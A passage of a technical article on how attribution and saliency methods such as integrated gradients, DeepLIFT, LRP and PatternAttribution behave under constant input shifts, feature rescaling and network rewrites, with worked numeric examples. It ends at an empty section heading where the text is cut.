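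Kindermans and colleagues tested integrated gradients with two baselines. The method failed the invariance test with an image of zeros and passed with a black image, which they defined as an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset.

Both results follow from the identity f₂(u) = f₁(u − m), where f₁ is the original network and f₂ is the shifted one. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients integrates along the path from 0 to x + m in the shifted network. Subtracting m from every point on that path gives the path from −m to x in the original network, with the same gradients and the same distance covered. The shifted network's scores with a zero baseline therefore equal the original network's scores with a baseline of −m.

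For the shift of −1, the baseline −m is an all-white image, so the test amounts to explaining one network twice, comparing the digit first with black and then with white. In the two-feature example, the scores go from (2, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), as they do for gradient times input, because the neuron stays on along both paths. Using the baseline (1, 1) in the original network gives the same result: (1 − 1) × 2 = 0 and (0.5 − 1) × −1 = 0.5.

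A completeness check doesn't detect this, because both maps pass it. The original scores add up to 1.5, which is the output of 2.5 minus the baseline's output of 1. The shifted scores add up to 0.5, which is 2.5 minus the baseline's new output of 2.

The black image passes because it shifts with the data. Its pixels are 0 in the [0, 1] encoding and −1 in the [−1, 0] encoding, so x − x′ stays the same for every pixel. In the example, if the smallest value was originally 0, the new baseline is (−1, −1) and the scores are (0 + 1) × 2 = 2 and (−0.5 + 1) × −1 = −0.5, as before. The next section discusses whether the method or the tester is at fault when a zero baseline does not shift with the data.

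Shapley values and DeepLIFT, which Kindermans and colleagues didn't test, behave the same way. Setting missing features to 0 in a Shapley calculation on the shifted network is equivalent to setting them to −m in the original. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on an input with those on a reference input, so shifting only one of the two inputs changes the comparison. On the two-feature neuron, both methods give the same scores as integrated gradients.

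A theorem by Srinivas and Fleuret seems to make such failures inevitable. They argue that within a region where a network is linear, a saliency map shouldn't depend on exactly where the input lies. They call this weak dependence and describe input invariance as a stronger form of it. They prove that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness in general. In one of their examples, a function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At (4, 4), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (10, 6), so the first feature looks more important. At (1.5, 1.5) it gives (2.5, 3.5), which reverses the order even though the same linear formula applies at both points.

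That is odd, but it doesn't explain why methods fail under a constant shift. Integrated gradients is complete and still passes the test whenever its baseline shifts by m. Passing the constant-shift test is a weaker requirement than weak dependence. The test compares two encodings of the same input, while the theorem concerns different inputs.

### SmoothGrad inherits the result

If the method inside SmoothGrad gives the same map for every input u in the original network as for u + m in the shifted one, then the maps also match for every noisy copy of the input, and their averages are equal. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as a sampling estimate of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model. In these terms, the two smoothed models are also a valid pair.

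SmoothGrad also inherits failures from the method it is applied to. When it is applied to gradient times input, its scores change by m times the averaged gradient, which need not be zero. In the heatmaps of Kindermans and colleagues, SmoothGrad passed when applied to the gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and integrated gradients with a black baseline, but failed when applied to gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

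### A checkerboard breaks the black baseline

The black baseline is a uniform image, so it can match a uniform shift but not a patterned one. Kindermans and colleagues showed this by adding a checkerboard to every digit and adjusting the biases to compensate. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, and only PatternAttribution's map stayed the same.

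Suppose the shift adds 0.5 to alternate squares and nothing to the rest. Black pixels on the unshifted squares are still 0, so the baseline, which is the smallest value in the dataset, is still 0. A black pixel on a shifted square is now 0.5 above the baseline, so its attribution changes from zero to 0.5 times its average gradient. The shifted squares therefore appear in the attribution map across the empty background.

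In the two-feature example, a shift of (0.5, 0) is enough to change the scores. The input becomes (1.5, 0.5), the corrected bias is 0, and the output is still 2.5. With the baseline still at (0, 0), the scores go from (2, −0.5) to (3, −0.5).

This failure depends on taking one minimum for the whole dataset. If the tester takes the minimum of each feature separately, the baseline in the example becomes (0.5, 0), and the scores return to (2, −0.5). A per-feature minimum moves by exactly m under any constant shift m, whether or not the shift is patterned. So the experiment is stronger evidence against a uniform baseline than against integrated gradients.

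### Writing a cat into the explanation

The checkerboard shows that an arbitrary pattern can leak into a map. Kindermans and colleagues then went further and chose the map they wanted, a hand-drawn cat, and solved for the shift that would produce it. For one particular digit x and desired scores ŝ, the shift is

m = ŝ / ∇f₁(x) − x

where the division is element by element.

For gradient times input, the formula works because the gradient doesn't depend on the shift. The shifted digit is x + m = ŝ / ∇f₁(x), and the bias edit guarantees that its gradient in the shifted network is still ∇f₁(x). Multiplying the two cancels the gradient and leaves ŝ.

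A constant shift can produce any scores in this way. For example, to get the scores (−3, 7) in the two-feature example, divide them by the gradient (2, −1). This gives a shifted input of (−1.5, −7), so the shift m is (−2.5, −7.5). The weighted shift w·m is 2.5, and the corrected bias is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The output is still −3 + 7 − 1.5 = 2.5, but gradient times input now returns (−3, 7). The shift m = −x makes every score zero because it makes the whole input zero.

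The formula is hard to use in practice because many pixels have gradients close to zero and would need enormous shifts. A pixel with a gradient of exactly zero can't receive any score. Kindermans and colleagues clipped the shift at ±0.3. Without clipping, the map would have shown only the cat.

After clipping, the scores no longer exactly equal ŝ. A background pixel (x = 0) outside the cat has a desired score of zero, so its shift is zero and it stays blank. A background pixel on the cat whose shift is clipped has a score of 0.3 times the size of its gradient, with the sign the designer wanted. On a white stroke outside the cat, the formula gives a shift of −1, but clipping limits it to −0.3, so 70% of the original score remains. The map should show a cat on top of a faded digit.

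The cat also appeared with LRP and with integrated gradients at both baselines, although the formula was designed for gradient times input. This is unsurprising for LRP, which is similar to gradient times input. The cat probably appeared with integrated gradients because the average gradient along the path often has the same sign as the gradient at its end. PatternAttribution again showed no cat.

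The tester designs the shift for one digit but has to add the same vector to all the other images. Those images have different gradients, so the cat's pixels would still change in their maps, but with no guarantee about the signs.

To produce a false explanation like this, someone must control both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases, so it would usually have to be the person who supplies the model. Anyone who looks at the heatmap will notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about audio and text, where a manipulated map wouldn't look strange. They note that normalizing the data to undo the exact shift would fix many of the methods, but they don't consider this a general solution because other transformations would need other remedies.

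### Is PatternAttribution invariant by construction?

PatternAttribution was the only method of its kind that was invariant to all three shifts. Kindermans and colleagues say it is invariant "by construction" because its root point comes from the covariance of the data, which compensates for the shift. That claim is correct for only one of their two formulas.

PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern a. Only the first layer is in question, because every later layer receives the same inputs in both networks and so has the same patterns. For a linear neuron, the pattern is

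a = cov[x, y] / (w · cov[x, y])

where y is the neuron's value before any ReLU. Adding a constant to x doesn't change a covariance, and the bias edit keeps y the same, so a stays the same too.

For a neuron followed by a ReLU, the printed formula replaces the covariance, above and below the line, with

E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

E₊ is an average over only those examples where y is positive, and E is an average over all of them. Substituting x + m for x gives

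E₊[(x + m)y] − E₊[x + m]E[y] = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) + m(E₊[y] − E[y])

The last term remains. The average of y over the examples where y is positive is larger than its average over all examples, unless y is positive on every example. So the recomputed pattern contains some of the shift for nearly any ReLU neuron.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* has the same mixed averages in its original derivation, so they aren't a misprint in the later paper. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues start from the full covariance of x and y and split it into a part from the examples with positive y and a part from the rest. A shift adds a leftover term to each part. The two terms cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs, so the full covariance doesn't change. The derivation then treats the two parts separately, so nothing cancels the term in the positive part, and the invariance is lost.

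A four-image dataset shows the effect. Take a neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias, and the inputs (1, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.5). Its outputs y are 1, 0.5, −1 and −0.5. A shift of m = (−1, −1) does not change the bias, because w·m = 0. The table gives the product of weight and pattern for each feature, which is also the feature's score for an input with y = 1.

| How the tester gets the pattern | Original | After the shift |
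|---|---|---|
| Linear covariance formula | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Printed ReLU formula, recomputed | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 1.2) |
| Printed ReLU formula, pattern carried over | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU formula with E₊[y] in place of E[y] | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The original answer of (1, 0) makes sense because the second feature has the same value whenever the neuron is on, so only the first can account for differences in the output. After the shift, the recomputed formula instead gives most of the credit to the second feature.

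An easy repair, shown in the last row, is to use E₊[y] in both places. The expression is then a true covariance over the examples where the neuron is on, and the leftover term is zero. Sixt and colleagues print the formula in this form when they derive their own version of the pattern, and they present it as the original. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, reprint it with E[y]. SignXAI, a Python package that includes a copy of the iNNvestigate toolkit's pattern code, averages x and xy over the active examples but y over all examples, so patterns it recomputes on shifted data will contain the leftover term.

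The simplest explanation for the matching MNIST heatmaps is that the experiment used the first network's patterns for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues don't state this, but they do mention patterns alongside weights as something the two networks share. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) has example code that works this way, loading stored patterns with the network and passing both to the analysis. Under this procedure, PatternNet and PatternAttribution both pass for any shift. But someone who receives only the shifted network and the shifted training data, and computes the patterns with the printed formula, should expect a different map. How different will depend on the size of the shift and on how often the first-layer neurons are off.

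Schwarzenberg and Castle's own method reintroduces the baseline. It averages PatternAttribution's modified gradient along the path that integrated gradients uses, then multiplies by the distance from the baseline. For a linear model, each score is the integrated-gradients score times a factor from the pattern. To pass the test, the method would need its baseline to shift with the input and its patterns to stay the same. They evaluated it by degrading 50,000 ImageNet images, which doesn't test either condition.

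### Later work

Reruns of the constant-shift test on newer methods are hard to find, and recent papers tend to cite the 2017 result instead of repeating the test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists sensitivity to input transformations that don't affect the model as one reason for caution about attribution methods. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) treats the shift as the input-side counterpart of its own test, which rewrites a network's parameters.

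*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) studies causal explanations of image classifiers, to which the algebra of the shift also applies. Such an explanation is a set of pixels rather than a list of scores. It is a smallest set that still produces the original class when a masking value replaces every other pixel. The search for this set uses only the model's outputs, so a constant shift can affect it only through the mask.

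The mask acts as a baseline. If the masking value shifts with the image, each masked image in the shifted network corresponds exactly to one in the original, and the same sets of pixels are sufficient to keep the class. If the mask stays at 0, a masked pixel in the shifted network corresponds to the value −m in the original. With a shift of −1 on MNIST, the hidden pixels would turn from black to white, and a different set of pixels might be needed to keep the class. Kelly and Chockler allow the mask to be a function that gives each pixel its own value, so it can follow a shift patterned like a checkerboard or a cat.

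## Deciding whether the baseline should move with the data

The main objection to the constant-shift test is that it is unfair to integrated gradients. With a baseline of zeros, the method failed on MNIST only because the tester shifted the digits but not the baseline. The failure may therefore come from the tester's choice of baseline rather than from integrated gradients.

If the baseline shifts with the input, integrated gradients passes for every shift vector m. Let f₂(u) = f₁(u − m) be the shifted network, and let the baseline be x′ in the original encoding and x′ + m in the new one. The proof takes two lines:

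- The distance from baseline to input stays the same: (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′.
- The gradients along the path stay the same: ∇f₂(x′ + m + α(x − x′)) = ∇f₁(x′ + α(x − x′)) for every α.

If the baseline shifts with the data and the second network's bias cancels the shift, the difference between input and baseline stays the same, as do the gradients along the path between them. Integrated gradients depends only on these, so the two networks' scores are identical. The proof holds whether the shift added to every input is uniform or a pattern such as a checkerboard or an image of a cat.

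*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) repeats the constant-shift experiment and argues that keeping the zero baseline fixed "lacks fairness". Tan shifted the baseline by the same amount as the digits, which restored the original attribution map for a uniform shift of 0.5 but not for a cross-shaped shift. Tan concluded that every baseline fails when the shift is not uniform.

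That conclusion contradicts the proof. Tan supports the conclusion with a curve that shows how uncertain the network's output is for uniform grey images, from dark to light. A uniform shift moves the curve sideways, but the cross-shaped shift distorts it. The distortion is expected because a plain grey image in the cross-shifted network corresponds to a grey image with a cross subtracted in the original. The curves for the two networks therefore describe different images, and neither follows the path that integrated gradients uses.

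The changed map must have another cause. The baseline may have received a uniform shift instead of the cross, or the new biases may not have cancelled the cross, as would happen in a convolutional network. A forward check on both the digits and the baselines could distinguish these cases. If the digits' outputs differ, the pair is invalid. If only the baselines' outputs differ, the baseline probably received the wrong shift.

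The objection doesn't apply to gradient times input or the basic LRP rule, because their formulas fix the reference point at zero and the user has no baseline to move.

### Who chooses the baseline

The reply to the objection is that integrated gradients requires a baseline, and the method doesn't determine which one is right. Kindermans and colleagues call the baseline a hyperparameter, a setting the user has to supply.

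If the user doesn't choose a baseline, the software often supplies one. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, DEEL-AI's *Integrated Gradients* and PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* document three Python implementations, and all three default to zeros. According to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, the user needs to choose the baseline carefully. But someone who keeps the default on two encodings of the same data will get two different attribution maps.

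A baseline of zero can also mean something the user didn't intend. A commenter on GitHub notes that Captum's default baseline, zero, is in effect the padding token for BERT, a language model that receives words as numbers from a vocabulary list. If the vocabulary were numbered differently, zero would stand for another token.

Benchmarks have adopted the convention too. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models with known correct attributions, calculated from a baseline of zero unless otherwise specified, because people typically consider zero neutral. A method that uses a different baseline could therefore score poorly even if its attributions are correct for that baseline.

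It makes sense, then, to test the rule that produces the baseline along with the formula. When the data shifts by m, the baseline the rule produces should also shift by m. The table applies this requirement to several baselines that Tan discusses.

| Rule for the baseline | Uniform shift | Patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | fails | fails |
| Smallest value in the dataset | passes | fails |
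| Average of the training data, feature by feature | passes | passes |
| Blurred copy of the input | passes | fails |
| Random noise from a fixed range | fails | fails |
| The uniform image that leaves the network most undecided | passes | fails |
| The image of any kind that leaves the network most undecided | passes | passes |

(The blurred copy passes only if the blur doesn't mix in zeros at the image's edges. The last two rules need a search range that shifts with the data, and the last also needs a search that finds the true maximum.)

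A rule can pass the constant-shift test and still give a poor baseline. A black baseline follows any uniform shift, but it always gives black pixels a score of zero, a problem the test can't detect. The documentation of Alibi, another Python library, warns that such scores would be misleading for a classifier that distinguishes day from night.

Experiments that remove the highest-scoring pixels don't easily settle the choice, because the tester has to replace those pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the replacement strongly affects how attribution methods rank in these experiments. Tan's version replaces the pixels with those of the image that leaves the network most undecided, then measures how undecided the network becomes. On a fully connected MNIST network, that image was also the best baseline for integrated gradients, with an average score of 0.321 against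 0.272 for an all-zero baseline. The test is probably biased towards this image, since it uses the same criterion to choose the baseline and to judge it.

### Affine scale invariance

Cost-sharing theory, which studies how to divide a joint cost among the people who caused it, has a requirement that makes the moving baseline explicit. The comparison there is always with no demand, so zero is the natural reference. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, needed to allow other references. In one of their examples, a firm wants to know why its spending on a foreign good rose from one quarter to the next, when the amount, the price and the exchange rate all changed. The reference is the earlier quarter's values.

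They adopted an axiom called affine scale invariance, under which neither a variable's unit nor its zero point may affect the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state it as follows. Pick one feature i and constants c ≠ 0 and d, and let

T(x) = (x₁, …, cxᵢ + d, …, xₙ)

An attribution method A satisfies the axiom if, whenever the inputs and baselines stay within the model's domain,

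A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F ∘ T⁻¹)

The model F ∘ T⁻¹ converts the feature back to its old unit and then applies F. The input, the baseline and the model all change together. When c = 1, the transformation shifts one feature by a constant and moves the baseline with it. Repeating this for each feature can produce any shift vector.

Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because the changes in distance and gradient cancel. The distance from baseline to input for feature i becomes (cxᵢ + d) − (cx′ᵢ + d) = c(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), while the gradient is divided by c. Shapley values with a baseline satisfy it because they use only the model's outputs, which don't change.

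Sun and Sundararajan also describe a tempting approach that violates the axiom. It attributes the final and starting values separately, each relative to zero, and subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose f = x₁x₂, and x₁ rises from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 2, so the output rises from 2 to 6. Relative to zero, the features share each output equally, so subtracting gives (3, 3) − (1, 1) = (2, 2), and x₂ gets half the credit although it never changed. Because the baseline is fixed at zero, the result depends on how x₂ is encoded. If x₂ is instead measured from 2, so that its value is 0 throughout, the same procedure gives (4, 0).

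Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the axiom to turn any chosen baseline into zero by shifting each feature so that its baseline value becomes 0. A baseline of zeros is harmless here because each zero stands for a value that someone chose.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only monotone path method that satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, and the path is monotone if no feature's value reverses direction along it. Symmetry means that two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

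Symmetry alone doesn't force the path to be straight, because it imposes nothing when the values differ. But if the input and baseline differ in every feature, recoding can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Affine scale invariance therefore forces the path to have the same shape for every such pair, and symmetry then makes it straight.

The earlier uniqueness claims, made by Sundararajan and colleagues in their 2017 paper on integrated gradients and by Sundararajan and Najmi, relied on theorems from cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that those theorems assume that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, and a path that doubles back is a counterexample to the 2017 claim about path methods. Lundstrom and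 colleagues repaired that claim by adding an axiom: if the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no score may be negative. Integrated gradients is the only baseline method, not just the only path method, that satisfies affine scale invariance together with this axiom and three others (linearity, completeness and a proportionality rule from cost sharing). The dispute was about which other methods satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't affect the calculation showing that integrated gradients satisfies affine scale invariance.

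### Rescaling a feature reverses the verdicts

The constant shift changes a feature's zero point but not its unit. Changing the unit gives nearly the opposite results for the simplest methods.

Suppose a model predicts a café's ice-cream sales as f = 0.5C + 2h, where C is the temperature in Celsius and h is the hours the café is open. The day's temperature is 20 °C and the baseline is 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, these become 68 °F and 50 °F, and the model becomes f = 0.5(F − 32)/1.8 + 2h. The table gives the score for temperature in four encodings of the same day.

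| Method | Celsius | Tenths of a degree Celsius | Kelvin | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.278 |
| Gradient times input | 10 | 10 | 146.6 | 18.9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline converted | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline left at the number 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 141.6 | 16.1 |

Converting Celsius to kelvin only shifts the input, so the gradient stays the same but gradient times input changes. Converting to tenths of a degree multiplies the input by c = 10 and the gradient by 1/c, so gradient times input stays the same. Converting to Fahrenheit changes both the unit and the zero point, so both the gradient and gradient times input change. Of these methods, only integrated gradients with a converted baseline gives the same score in every unit.

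These changes can reorder the features. If the café is open for 8 hours, gradient times input gives the hours a score of 16, which is more than temperature's 10 in Celsius but less than its 18.9 in Fahrenheit. The gradient alone is 2 for hours and 0.5 for temperature in degrees Celsius, so hours ranks first. If temperature is in tens of degrees Celsius, its gradient is 5 and it ranks first.

Whether the gradient has failed depends on what its user wants. A rise of 0.5 per degree Celsius is the same rate as a rise of 0.278 per degree Fahrenheit, so the gradient is correct in either unit. It becomes misleading when someone ranks features by it as if it measured their contributions, because the features may have different units. This rarely matters for images, since all the pixels usually have the same or nearly the same scale.

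A tester can build a rescaled pair by multiplying feature i by c and dividing its first-layer weights by c. The biases stay the same. In a convolutional network, the scale has to be the same across a whole colour channel, but zero padding causes no trouble, because zero times c is still zero. Applying the formulas from the previous section to such a pair gives these predictions:

| Method | Constant shift | Rescaling one feature |
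|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop | same | changes |
| Gradient times input | changes | same |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changes | same |
| Integrated gradients, converted baseline | same | same |
| LRP, zero root point | changes | same |
| LRP, squared weights in the first layer | same | changes |
| PatternAttribution, patterns carried over | same | changes |
| PatternAttribution, printed ReLU formula recomputed | changes | same |
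| Grad-CAM | same | same |

A method that ignores the input's value can still give different scores when a feature is rescaled, as the squared-weights rule shows. For a neuron with weights (2, −1) and relevance 2.5, the rule gives the scores (2, 0.5). Doubling the first feature's values halves its weight, so the weights become (1, −1) and the scores become (1.25, 1.25). PatternAttribution avoids this change only if the patterns are recomputed on the rescaled data, because the feature's pattern then grows by c and cancels the smaller weight. SmoothGrad again passes or fails with the method it averages, provided that the tester also rescales the noise for that feature.

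### Preprocessing that allows a test

Shifts and per-feature scaling do not change what each feature means. Temperature is still temperature in Fahrenheit, so its scores before and after the change can be compared. Affine scale invariance covers exactly these transformations, because it is defined for changes to one feature at a time.

Whitening and principal component analysis are common preprocessing steps that mix features. Principal component analysis replaces the features with weighted sums that are uncorrelated across the dataset, and whitening also gives the new features equal variance. A simple mix replaces x₁ and x₂ with s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂, so the function F = x₁ becomes (s + t)/2. For the input (1, 0) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) in the original features and (½, ½) in the new ones. The scores can differ without contradiction because s and t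 each combine x₁ and x₂. A tester can directly compare only the sum of the scores, which is 1 in both cases.

The tester can still attribute the output to the original features by treating the mixing step as part of the model. But then both models receive the same input and compute the same function, so this becomes a test of implementation invariance.

Taking the logarithm of a feature is an intermediate case. The result still corresponds to a single original feature, but a straight path in logarithms is curved in the original values. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 1) and input (4, 2), integrated gradients gives (4.5, 2.5) in the original values and about (4.67, 2.33) after taking logarithms of both features. Shapley values are (4.5, 2.5) in both encodings because they depend only on outputs at combinations of input and baseline values, not on a path. The change in integrated gradients doesn't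 violate affine scale invariance, which covers only affine transformations of a feature.

### Normalization as a remedy

Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalizing the data before attribution to undo the shift. Suppose the pipeline subtracts each feature's average over the training data. If all the data shifts by m, the average shifts by m too, and the network receives the same numbers as before. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation also removes the effect of its unit.

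This also works for gradients. If the café's temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C (14.4 °F), the gradient per standard deviation is 0.5 × 8 = 4 in Celsius and 0.278 × 14.4 = 4 in Fahrenheit.

Every method passes if the pipeline normalizes in this way, because the tester runs one network twice on identical numbers. But subtracting a single average for the whole image removes only a uniform shift and leaves a checkerboard shift in place. The tester also has to recompute the averages after the shift, because otherwise the shift reaches the network.

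Users still have to choose a baseline after normalization. Zero now represents the average of the training data, so a user who accepts the default baseline of zero compares each input with that average. Tan's MNIST images, for example, ranged from −0.42 to 2.82 after preprocessing. Zero was therefore a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white, so a method with a zero baseline can assign attribution to the black background.

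The scores also depend on the dataset. If one café normalizes with an average temperature of 10 °C and another with 15 °C, gradient times input gives a 20 °C day a score of 5 at the first and 2.5 at the second, even though both use the same sales formula. This may be reasonable if each owner wants a comparison with a typical local day, but it is a problem if the owners compare scores without knowing that their references differ.

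Normalization is a good way to protect attribution scores from arbitrary encodings, as long as the user reports the feature averages and wants them as the baseline. It doesn't handle transformations that mix features.

### When zero has a meaning

Some features have a real zero, such as no ink in a pixel or no dose for a patient, and a user may well want scores that depend on it. If a model predicts blood pressure from a drug dose, a natural way to measure the drug's contribution is to compare the predictions at the given dose and at zero.

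Even for a drug dose, the baseline should represent the absence of the drug, not the number 0. If the dose is stored as milligrams above a standard 50 mg, a patient without the drug has the value −50, and a baseline left at 0 would compare each patient with someone on the standard dose. Changing milligrams to grams causes no such problem, because a dose of zero is zero in both units. Gradient times input uses a meaningful reference for a feature whose zero means absence, but not for temperature in Celsius, where zero is only the freezing point of water.

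Zero can be the wrong baseline even when it is a meaningful value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) discusses a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A user would like a negative attribution to indicate disease. Suppose each cubic centimetre adds 2 to the score for "healthy", a patient has a volume of 2.5, and a healthy volume is 3.5. With a baseline of zero, the patient's attribution is +5, and every other patient's is also positive. With the healthy volume as the baseline, the attribution is −2, which correctly indicates that the patient's volume is low.

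The purpose of the explanation can also determine the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who was refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that those features get no score and the explanation covers only what the applicant can influence.

Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which two baselines are both legitimate. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives attributions of (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). The first explains the effect of adding both features, and the second explains the effect of adding x₂ when x₁ is already present.

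### Evidence from a model of fly vision

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested whether attributions measure different things under different baselines, using connections inside a network instead of input features. The network, flyvis, models the fruit fly's visual system and has 604 classes of connections between cell types. Dhawan disabled each class in turn and measured how much the network's estimate of motion changed.

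Disabling a connection requires a decision about what replaces its signal. Dhawan used three replacements:

- **Zero:** no signal at all.
- **Held-out mean:** the connection's average signal on other movies.
- **Counterfactual:** its signal, frame by frame, on a movie from the other of the two behaviours in the study.

Each replacement gives its own set of true effects. Dhawan then checked how well integrated gradients and edge attribution patching predicted these effects in ten trained versions of the model. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement from a single gradient, much as gradient times input does. The table gives one rank correlation between predicted and true effects for each behaviour.

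| True effects measured with | Method | Scores computed for zero | Scores computed for the same replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Edge attribution patching | 0.900, 0.886 | (the same scores) |
| Zero | Integrated gradients | 0.777, 0.614 | (the same scores) |
| Held-out mean | Edge attribution patching | 0.190, 0.062 | 0.884, 0.860 |
| Held-out mean | Integrated gradients | 0.122, 0.007 | 0.565, 0.385 |
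| Counterfactual | Edge attribution patching | 0.279, −0.033 | 0.813, 0.762 |
| Counterfactual | Integrated gradients | 0.218, −0.061 | 0.638, 0.118 |

Scores computed for replacement with zero predicted the effects of zeroing well but the effects of the other replacements badly. Recomputing them for the matching replacement restored most of the agreement, especially for edge attribution patching, so the methods themselves weren't broken. Dhawan explains most of the discrepancy by a mismatch between the causal question and how the scores were constructed. The weak result of 0.118 is harder to interpret because the second behaviour's output was very small in most of the ten models.

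Changes in rank among unimportant connections can't explain the whole mismatch. When Dhawan restricted the comparison to connections with large true effects under the held-out mean, edge attribution patching's correlation was still only 0.132 with scores computed for zero, compared with 0.783 with matched scores.

Dhawan also tried replacing each signal with its average over the same movie, and found that this average leaked information about the movie. With this baseline, very small sets of connections seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases, but only 3 of those sets contained any route from the light-sensing cells to the output. Tan similarly criticises baselines computed from the image being explained, because they can still contain the outline of the object.

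The choice of replacement mattered much less for finding the most influential connections. A connection from the true top 20 outranked one from outside it more than 91% of the time on average, whichever replacement the scores were computed for. But the methods' own top 20 contained only 9 to 13 of the true top 20 on average, and matched edge attribution patching did best.

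## Rewriting layers without changing the function

A tester can also keep the input and the baseline fixed and rewrite the network without changing the function it computes. This tests implementation invariance, and methods that use a network's internal layers are the most likely to fail.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed this requirement in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). A year later, they made it an axiom and supported it with two small networks.

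### Two networks, one function

The two networks are

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ only in where they subtract the 1. In f the subtraction comes after x₁ has passed through its own ReLU, and in g it comes before. To prove that the outputs are always equal, it is enough to check two cases:

- If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outer ReLU receives the same number in both networks.
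- If x₁ is below 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative, so f = 0. ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero, so the outer ReLU in g receives −ReLU(x₂), which is never positive, and g = 0 too.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients uses the path (3α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this path, both outputs stay at 0 until α = ½ and then equal 2α − 1. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the path and (1, −1) on the second, so its average is (½, −½). Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives the scores (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

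DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses ratios of changes from the baseline instead of slopes, and here the ratios differ.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU for x₁ | input 0 to 3, output 0 to 3, ratio 1 | input −1 to 2, output 0 to 2, ratio ⅔ |
| ReLU for x₂ | ratio 1 | ratio 1 |
| Outer ReLU | input −1 to 1, output 0 to 1, ratio ½ | input 0 to 1, output 0 to 1, ratio 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
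| Score of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so a completeness check doesn't detect the problem. Both pairs are also defensible. Switching on x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and switching on x₂ then lowers it to 1, which gives (2, −1). Shapley values average this with the opposite order and give (1.5, −0.5). The problem is that where the −1 is written determines which pair DeepLIFT returns.

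Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different scores for f and g. This result depends on how LRP treats biases. If biases receive no share of the relevance, LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT in this example, (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If they do receive a share, LRP reduces to gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

### Why ratios don't chain

By the chain rule, multiplying the slopes along each route from an input to the output and adding the products gives the slope of the whole function, however it is split into layers. At (3, 1), every ReLU in f and g is on and has a slope of 1, so both functions have the gradient (1, −1).

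Ratios of finite changes follow no such rule once several features feed into one unit. In f, the outer ReLU's ratio of ½ describes what happens when x₁ and x₂ both move from the baseline to their actual values, but DeepLIFT applies it to each feature separately. The threshold of 1 is in the outer ReLU, so it halves the scores of both features. In g, the threshold is in x₁'s own ReLU, so the whole reduction comes from x₁'s score.

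The counterexample proves that DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, but not that its scores are usually far off. In the experiments of *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), DeepLIFT was most often a good approximation of integrated gradients, but it was a poor one on recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

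### Which methods depend on the weights

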